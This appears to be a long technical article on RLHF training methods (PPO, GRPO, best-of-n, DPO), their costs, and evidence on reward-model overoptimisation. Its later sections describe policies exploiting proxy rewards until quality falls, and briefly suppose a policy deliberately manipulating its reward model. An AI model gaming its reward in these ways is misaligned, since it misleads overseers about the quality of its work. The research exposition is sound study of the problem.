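*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that PPO's clipping keeps the policy near a recent version of itself, while the KL penalty keeps it near the starting model. Many small clipped steps can still add up to a large change, so clipping does not replace the KL penalty.

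Stiennon and colleagues found that PPO reached higher rewards when the value function was a separate network than when it shared weights with the policy. They think early updates to the value function can damage what the policy learned in pretraining if the two share weights. A separate network needs more memory, but it can start from the reward model's weights, which already encode a good deal about what makes a summary score well.

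### Group relative policy optimisation

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to avoid using a value function. The report's reasons are that the value function is usually about as large as the policy and that it is hard to train, because it has to make an estimate at every token while the reward model gives a score only at the last one.

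GRPO gets its expectation from other texts for the same prompt. The policy writes a group of them, the reward model scores each, and the advantage of text $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. If four summaries of a post score 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 2.0, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation about 0.65. Their advantages are then −1.23, −0.31, 0 and 1.54. Every token in a summary gets that summary's advantage, and the update uses the same clipping as PPO. *DeepSeekMath* also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training objective, where it no longer affects the advantages.

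Subtracting the group's mean suits reward models trained on comparisons because it removes the unknown offset in each post's scores. *DeepSeekMath* likewise notes that scoring texts relative to one another matches how reward models learn.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, doubling every reward changes nothing, whereas it would normally act like halving $\beta$. The division also enlarges small differences. If a group's summaries are almost equally good, their scores may differ mainly because of errors in the reward model, and the division makes these errors as large as real differences in another group.

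Much of the recent work uses GRPO. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it for a large general-purpose model, and *DeepDiver* (2025) uses it to train models that search the web. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies it to questions whose answers a program can check. The reward for such questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so success on them is limited evidence of how GRPO performs with a learned reward.

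Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO with a learned reward in 2026, training a 3-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model for 600 steps with $\beta$ at 0.02. GRPO is still usually compared with PPO, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains it mainly by what it removes from PPO.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged and gives the user the highest-scoring of $n$ texts from the starting model. Choosing in this way still changes the distribution of the texts that users receive, so it has a KL divergence from the starting model. The standard formula is

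$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

We can derive it by ranking all the starting model's possible texts by reward and giving each a position $u$ between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$ at $u$, which is also the ratio of its probability to the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, where $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$ for the best of $n$ draws.

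The divergence grows slowly with $n$, from about 1.8 nats at $n = 16$ to about 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 texts per prompt and reached only about 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier work had treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. Its derivation treats the possible texts as a continuous range, which ignores the chance that the model writes the same text twice. With the three summaries above and $n = 4$, best-of-n returns C 59% of the time, and the true divergence is 0.56 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As $n$ grows, the formula rises without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds 1.61 nats, the divergence of always returning C. The error is small when repeats are unlikely, which is normally true of long texts because each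 possible text is so improbable.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that best-of-n beats a single text from the starting model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, if the text with the higher reward wins. With $n = 4$ the limit is 80%, because the single text is in effect a fifth draw and each of the five draws is equally likely to have the highest reward.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can reach similar quality at very different KL divergences. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward and found that labellers rated them about equally, although the PPO policies had moved farther from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

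### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, from the ideal policy. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

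This still contains the sum $Z(x)$ that nobody can calculate. But Bradley and Terry's model predicts a labeller's choice from the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction that uses only the two texts' probabilities under the policy and the starting model. Putting it into the usual reward model loss gives

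$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is again the text that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The policy now doubles as the reward model. Its score for a text is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the text has become since the start of training.

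When training starts, the policy and the starting model are identical, so every score is zero and the predicted preference for every pair is 50%. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has multiplied the preferred summary's probability by $e^3$ and the rejected one's by $e^{-2}$. The scores are then 0.3 and −0.2, the predicted preference is 62%, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly produce larger updates. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the policy could degenerate.

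DPO and reinforcement learning have the same ideal policy in theory, but they learn from different texts. DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons between texts that may come from another model. With a separate reward model, developers can also score new texts from the policy as it improves, including texts for posts that no labeller has judged.

In the original experiments, DPO still did at least as well as PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model of about 6 billion parameters on Stiennon's comparisons and asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to judge the results against the human-written summaries. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's won 57%. When people compared the two directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

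A simpler test, in which models wrote positive film reviews, suggests why. An automatic classifier supplied the true reward, and DPO achieved more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. PPO's shortfall in that test must therefore have come from the optimisation, not from errors in a learned reward. These results come from the paper that introduced DPO and involve fairly small models, so they don't settle which method is better in general.

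According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO is much simpler to implement and more stable to train. The derivation has not changed since, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents it in the same form.

### What each method costs

The costs differ in how many networks developers must hold in memory and how many texts the policy must write.

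| Method | Networks in use during training | Texts written during training | Texts written per answer in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, starting model, reward model, value function | One or more per prompt | 1 |
| GRPO | Policy, starting model, reward model | A group per prompt | 1 |
| DPO | Policy, starting model | None | 1 |
| Best-of-n | None, once the reward model exists | None | $n$ |

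In Stiennon's largest run, the policy, the reward model, the value function and the supervised model used as the starting point each had 6.7 billion parameters. Training the policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days on 2020 hardware.

Lambert's RLHF Book gives two more recent figures for reinforcement learning: 147,000 GPU-hours (about 6,100 GPU-days) for DeepSeek's R1, and four weeks on 200 GPUs (5,600 GPU-days) for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from 2025. These figures show how much the compute used for reinforcement learning has grown. Because both runs trained larger models on tasks with checkable answers, the figures don't show how much compute it would take to repeat the summarisation work today.

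GRPO saves the memory that PPO needs for a value function, but generating extra texts uses up some of that saving. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another edition of Lambert's textbook, explains that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt than PPO because a text's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

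DPO does not sample during training, though it still needs the comparisons. Best-of-n needs no policy training, but generating each answer takes $n$ times as much computation, plus the computation to score all $n$ texts. That may be acceptable for a few hundred summaries, but Rafailov and colleagues consider it impractical for regular use even at moderate $n$. Developers can avoid this repeated computation by training a model to imitate the highest-scoring texts. Beirami and colleagues cite Meta's language model Llama 2 as an example.

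## Do the optimised models beat supervised ones?

Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred summaries from their optimised policies to those from much larger supervised models, but the policies had also learned from far more human judgement. Later studies compared the two methods more fairly and gave the supervised models better training examples.

### The Reddit experiment

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long, to reduce the influence of length on the judgements. They held back about 5% of the remaining 123,169 posts for validation. Labellers compared the posters' own summaries with summaries from supervised models and from policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

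Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the posters' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the policy's size. If Bradley and Terry's formula also holds for whole systems, these rates imply that labellers would choose the small policy over the large supervised model about two times in three. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' roughly 70% of the time.

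The researchers also asked labellers to rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policies scored higher than the supervised models on all four, with the largest difference in coverage, which is how much of the post's important information the summary includes. Labellers gave the top overall mark to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, 20% of its supervised baseline's and 23% of those written by the posters themselves.

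One of the study's examples is a post by a 20-year-old man who wants tips for a date at the beach. The supervised model's summary includes his questions about what they should do and what he should bring, and mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. The policy's summary includes the same questions and adds that this is his first date, that they are cycling there, and that he is nervous. It leaves out how recently they met but is still three words longer.

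### How much of the gain is length?

The policies learned to write longer summaries, because labellers tended to prefer them within the 48-token limit. To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their comparisons that predicts the labeller's choice from which systems wrote the two summaries and how long each one is. It can be written as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

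where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two systems, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ the effect of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of how often A would win if its summaries were no longer than B's.

For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and a policy with a 70% win rate writes summaries 25% longer than the references. The logarithm of 1.25 is about 0.22, and subtracting it from the log-odds of winning lowers the predicted win rate to 65%. With the real correction, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy lost around five points and still beat the posters' summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between this policy and its supervised baseline. The policy also did better than the baseline at every summary length the researchers examined.

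Setting the lengths equal does not separate padding from useful detail, so it may remove some of the real improvement along with any preference for length itself. The policies improved most in coverage, and covering more of a post usually takes more words.

### Equal labelling time

A bigger problem for the comparison is that the policy had more human data. The supervised baseline learned only from the posters' summaries, while the policy started from that baseline and also learned from the labellers' comparisons. For a fair test, Stiennon and colleagues would have had to pay the same labellers to spend the same time writing good summaries, and train the supervised model on those. They acknowledge this and explain that it would have been too expensive.

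To check that their supervised training was competent, the researchers applied the same procedure to news articles. The resulting model scored 42.49 on ROUGE-1, slightly above the 42.04 scored by the leading system of mid-2019. A badly trained baseline is therefore unlikely, but competent training does not make up for the quality of the Reddit summaries.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, ran the missing comparison on a different task, summarising passages from novels. The same trained labellers wrote summaries (demonstrations) and chose between summaries (comparisons). The researchers trained 6-billion-parameter supervised models on a quarter, half and all of the demonstrations. They then trained the first two models further by reinforcement learning, using about as many comparisons for each as it had received demonstrations.

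A comparison took about a third as long to collect as a demonstration, so the labelling time for each mixture can be expressed as an equivalent number of demonstrations.

| Human data | Cost, in demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 10,000 | |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | about 6,700 | About as good as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 20,000 | |
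| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | about 13,300 | Significantly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

At first, one comparison was about as useful as one demonstration. Beyond roughly 10,000 demonstrations, further demonstrations added little and comparisons became far more useful. Even in the smaller experiment, using comparisons took about a third less labelling time to reach the same quality.

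This is the best evidence that the advantage of reinforcement learning does not come only from extra labelling, but it rests on only two reinforcement learning runs, with one model size and a single round of training each. Both runs started from a supervised model trained on at least 5,000 demonstrations, so the experiment supports using comparisons after demonstrations but does not test whether comparisons can replace demonstrations altogether.

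Wu and colleagues also summarised whole books by having a model summarise passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on. At 175 billion parameters, the policies trained by reinforcement learning clearly beat the supervised model. The improvement was smaller at 6 billion. The researchers told labellers to judge each summary's quality for its length, which should have limited the advantage of longer summaries.

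The highest-rated supervised summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* spends two sentences on a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, while the highest-rated summary from the optimised policy covers his healthcare law and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. But the policies in this part of the study were trained with much more human data than the supervised model, and on average their summaries were still far worse than those written by people who had read the books. Further training did not always help, since the last 175-billion-parameter policy was noticeably worse than the one before it.

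### InstructGPT and an open replication

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general instructions. It introduced InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models built from GPT-3 and trained mostly on requests that customers had sent to the company. Nearly half the requests in the reward model's data asked for original text, such as a short story about a bear at the beach, and only about 4% asked for summaries.

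In the study's best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because InstructGPT had also been trained to imitate human-written answers and GPT-3 had not. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers.

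A better test compares the optimised model with one that has been through the supervised stage. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against their baseline, apparently the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. Two other models, which they fine-tuned on large public collections of language tasks, won only 27% and 30% of the time against the same baseline. The gap between these models and the baseline shows that public collections of tasks with short, easily marked answers were a poor substitute for supervised data written in response to real requests.

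As in the Reddit study, the optimised model had more human data than the supervised one. Labellers supplied answers for about 13,000 prompts in the supervised stage and ranked models' answers to about 33,000 in the reward stage. Reinforcement learning also made the model worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning, which did not make the answers less popular with labellers.

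Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly replicated the whole procedure from the Reddit work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size four times with different random seeds and reported the runs that failed. The optimised policies again improved considerably on the supervised models they started from, and more so at larger sizes. The two larger ones also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5 judged these comparisons, so the replication shows that other researchers can reproduce the training but adds no new evidence about what people prefer.

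Huang and colleagues also describe how small programming choices can affect a comparison. Models learn to stop writing by predicting a special token that marks the end of a text. Many developers also use this token to fill unused space in a batch, and because training ignores the filler, it ignores the ending too. The resulting model often fails to stop, which adds to the tendency of optimised policies to write too much. In Stiennon's comparisons, Huang and colleagues found that the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, with medians of 32 and 30 tokens.

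### Better examples for the supervised side

Labellers can also help a supervised model by explaining how to improve its summaries. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had InstructGPT summarise 100 Reddit posts and wrote a criticism of each summary themselves. InstructGPT then produced 20 revisions of each summary. The researchers used another model to select the revision closest in meaning to the criticism, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected revisions.

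On 100 new posts, the fine-tuned model's summaries won 51% of the time against the posters' own. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries won 44%, and InstructGPT without further training won 35%. Roughly matching the posters with 100 written criticisms and no reinforcement learning in the new training would be remarkably efficient. But the margin of error was five points either way, and the researchers knew the task well enough to write unusually helpful criticism.

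A larger experiment did not reproduce the result. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), hired annotators worked on 5,000 posts, at a total cost of $40,000 including the human evaluations. For each post, the same annotator compared two summaries, criticised a third, and wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens. With 100 criticisms, the fine-tuned model did worse than the instruction-trained model that had written the original summaries. The researchers think this was largely because the annotators' criticism was more varied. Choosing refinements by similarity to the criticism, as in the first study, worked no better than choosing at random, so they used the language model to choose instead.

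Other people preferred the annotators' summaries to the original posters' 72% of the time, so beating the posters is a modest standard. Stiennon's larger policy had a similar uncorrected win rate against posters' summaries, but the judges and posts were different, so the two figures don't show that the policy wrote as well as a careful annotator.

The researchers compared several ways of using the annotators' work on all 5,000 posts by measuring how often each method's summaries beat human-written ones on 698 test posts.

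| Method | Win rate against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| Instruction-trained GPT-3 without further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on that model's summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements, with best-of-64 | 50.8% |

The first four figures have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the small advantage of refinements over human-written summaries could be chance. The last figure comes from a separate evaluation, but the jump is far too large for that to explain it. The researchers got this figure by training a reward model on the annotators' comparisons and using it to pick the best of 64 summaries. Even the instruction-trained model, the weakest in the table, beat every fine-tuned model when the reward model chose among 64 of its summaries.

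This is strong evidence for learned rewards, because the supervised models had good examples and the same annotators supplied both kinds of data. However, it applies to best-of-n, not reinforcement learning. Length may also have contributed to the result. When the researchers tested ways of choosing among five refinements, the longest beat a random choice 65% of the time, while the one a language model chose using the best prompt did so 58% of the time.

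The experiment also suggests that good human examples did not help more because GPT-3 had trouble reproducing what made them better. The annotators' summaries were harder for GPT-3 to predict than the refinements, and after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of either kind, it still imitated the refinements more closely.

By 2026, developers could also take their training examples from much stronger language models, as Banerjee and colleagues did, so a supervised model trained on Reddit users' summaries is an outdated baseline.

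### Is judging easier than writing?

Stiennon and colleagues expected learned rewards to be most useful where good demonstrations take a lot of skill or time. A network may also need less data to learn to tell good summaries from bad ones than to learn to write good ones.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, starting with a reason to doubt that a separate reward model could help at all. The reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, so its scores for new summaries add no information about those preferences. DPO trains the policy directly on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the best solution in each case.

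In practice, training with a reward model worked better than training directly on the human comparisons. Using Stiennon's data and Pythia models, the researchers trained one policy with DPO on the comparisons. For the second policy, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers used the best and worst as a new pair for DPO. The second policy was consistently better when GPT-4o judged the results, and the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers reduced the number of human comparisons.

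This seems to contradict Rafailov and colleagues' finding that DPO did at least as well as PPO, but that comparison was between two different training algorithms. Swamy and colleagues used DPO on both sides, with the same settings and, in the main comparison, the same number of updates. They also tuned ordinary DPO extensively, and it scored much better than in earlier work.

Their explanation is that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one. In their example of a maze, a model that judges routes needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a model that produces routes must learn which way to turn in every square. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the comparisons may be enough to learn a good judge but not a good writer. Reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that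 scores highly under the judge, which rules out the many policies that fit the comparisons but aren't the best under any simple reward.

DPO still has to solve the harder problem. It scores a summary implicitly, through the probability of each token, and a good probability for the next token depends on everything that might follow it. A separate reward model only has to judge the finished summary. When Swamy and colleagues made a reward model compute its score token by token, its accuracy on unseen comparisons fell, even though the data and starting network were the same.

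Two further experiments tested cases where writing should be no harder than judging. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries and GPT-4o supplied the preferences. The reward model improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summary, which a model could then simply copy. The reward model brought no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO brought a little, so there was still room to improve.

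The researchers also tested other explanations. Using the reward model on nearly three times as many posts hardly changed the result, so the policy is unlikely to have benefited merely from seeing more examples. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, as one would expect if judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

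Swamy and colleagues say their explanation has the least evidence against it, but they don't claim to have ruled out every other factor. They tested only one kind of summary and used a language model as the judge. Because their baseline was DPO, the experiments show the value of a separate reward model, not the value of using comparisons instead of human-written examples. They argue that similar reasoning applies to supervised fine-tuning, but for summaries the direct evidence on that question is still Wu's 2021 experiment.

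The advantage should also shrink as data grows, because with unlimited comparisons a policy could learn everything it needed directly, and a separate reward model would add nothing. For Reddit summaries, the steady gap suggests that the available data is far from that point.

Judging is not always easy for people either. Anyone can read a Reddit post and compare two summaries in a few minutes, but checking a summary of a novel requires reading the novel first. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example as their method of dividing books into passages. That method introduced other errors, because neither the model nor the labeller saw the rest of the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, and the model summarised it as a marriage proposal.

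## What happens when the score is optimised too far?

Stiennon's final policies stayed fairly close to the supervised models they started from, at a KL divergence of 18 nats for the smaller policy and 14 for the larger one. To find out what happens farther away, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalty weights against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned from about three-quarters as much data. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

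Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preference fell as the scores rose. The researchers published samples from a policy that had reached 250 nats, which they describe as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, although the rough gist of each post survived.

Optimising the learned score too far is called overoptimisation. Researchers call the learned score the proxy reward. The gold reward is the standard it stands in for, which here is the labellers' preference.

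### Replacing people with a larger reward model

Measuring the curve precisely with people would be expensive. Estimating a single win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons. Each curve needs many win rates, and comparing reward models takes many curves. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of the labellers.

The researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT's prompts, and the researchers labelled whichever answer had the higher gold score as the preferred one. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n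 or by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored its answers with the gold model. They set the average score of the starting policy to zero and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it ranked a sentence about tornadoes highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

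### Two laws for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues describe these curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root behaves like a distance because, for small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. For best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively, the gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

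The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. A larger $a$ raises the curve, and a larger $b$ makes it turn down sooner.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$. Setting it to zero gives $\log d = a/b - 1$, so the peak is at

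$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R = b\,e^{a/b - 1}$$

With illustrative values of $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.16$ for best-of-n, the peak is at $d = 2.5$. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 texts per prompt.

| Texts per prompt | KL divergence in nats | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
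| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 texts, and even using 60,000 loses only 7% of the gain. For reinforcement learning with $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.15$, the gold reward peaks at 1.11 when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, or about 55 nats. It falls to 0.68 by 218 nats, and at about 400 nats the policy is no better than the starting model.

Under both laws, stopping too early loses less of the gain than going too far. At half the peak distance, which takes a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak, a policy has 75% of the maximum gain under the best-of-n law and about 85% under the reinforcement learning law. At twice the peak distance, the gain from reinforcement learning falls to 61% of its maximum and the gain from best-of-n falls to zero. Best-of-n is very unlikely to get that far in practice, because in the example above it would need about 200 billion texts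 per prompt.

The researchers chose the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 texts per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning law also extrapolated well, from low KL divergences to higher ones, but it can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. A version without this fault extrapolated much worse. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

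Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward rather than against the distance. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in the proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaks higher.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models allow more optimisation. With the training data and the policy held fixed, both constants for best-of-n changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same at every size and $b$ fell as the reward model grew. Because $b$ is in the exponent of the peak formula, a small change in it moves the peak a lot. In the example above, lowering $b$ by 10% moves the peak from 55 nats to 106 and raises the best gold reward by about a quarter.

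More comparisons also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but the researchers found no clean formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the average loss on unseen pairs was 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons reduced it only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The minimum number of comparisons needed to do noticeably better than guessing was about the same for small and large reward models, although this contradicts some of the team's other findings and may be peculiar to this set-up.

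Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the reward model's errors faster. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was about the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it wrote better answers to begin with.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the same decline in gains across a much wider range of policy sizes, from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. They trained the policies against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model and tested them on maths, programming and science questions. The average gain shrank from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. During long training runs, the reward rose steadily, but the test results improved quickly at first and then hardly at all.

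The reasoning tests had checkable answers, so they are indirect evidence about writing. A 32-billion-parameter reward model produced better policies than a 9-billion-parameter one on those tests, but worse ones on the only test of general chat answers. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model had fitted noise in the preference data. A larger reward model is therefore not a reliable remedy when the labels are inconsistent.

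### Why the gold reward falls

Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways a target can fail, and Gao and colleagues use this classification to interpret their two scaling laws.

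Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a text's proxy reward is its gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both average zero. A text with a very high proxy reward is probably good, but its error is probably also in its favour. If both quantities are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a text with proxy reward $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

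If the variance of $X$ is 1 and that of $Z$ is 0.5, the fraction is two-thirds. A text with a proxy reward of 3 then has an expected gold reward of 2, and a text with a proxy reward of 6 has an expected gold reward of 4. The shortfall doubles from 1 to 2, but the gold reward still rises. Because the fraction is always positive, noise of this kind can make optimisation gain less than the proxy reward suggests, but it never makes the expected gold reward fall. The measured curves eventually turn down, so either the noise breaks the formula's assumptions or something else also lowers the gold reward.

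Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces texts unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. The policy can then write far longer answers than any the labellers saw, past the point where extra length helps. In the two laws, $b$ mainly reflects extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart affects the first term, where it makes $a$ smaller than the slope of the proxy reward.

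Causal Goodhart occurs when the reward model favours a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but adding words does not make an answer informative. In these experiments, the effect would look much like that of noise. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. The researchers thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that the laws might break down for more capable ones.

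### How much optimisation a dataset can support

The missing formula for data came four years later. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ sets the limit. If $K$ is below $\log M$, the policy has not used all the information in the comparisons, and moving farther from the starting model can help. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, a larger budget brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

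They prove this for a simplified model in which every possible text has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. For each prompt, a random fraction $q$ of the texts are suitable answers. The starting policy chooses among these without information about their rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$.

The limit from the KL budget follows from a standard inequality. For a policy whose divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$, and for any $t > 0$, the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

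$$t\,\Delta \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \le K + \frac{t^2 s^2}{2}$$

where $R$ is the reward of the chosen text and $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average under the starting policy. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the value that makes the bound smallest, $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, gives $\Delta \le s\sqrt{2K}$.

The number of comparisons limits the expected reward a policy can reach. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different texts, of which about $2qM$ suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other text, so the expected reward of every other text stays at the average. Even with the exact reward of every compared text, a policy could do no better than pick the best of about $2qM$ random draws. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. It is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 draws and about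 4.9 for a million. The expected maximum of $N$ draws is close to $s\sqrt{2\log N}$, which is why the limit depends on the logarithm of $M$.

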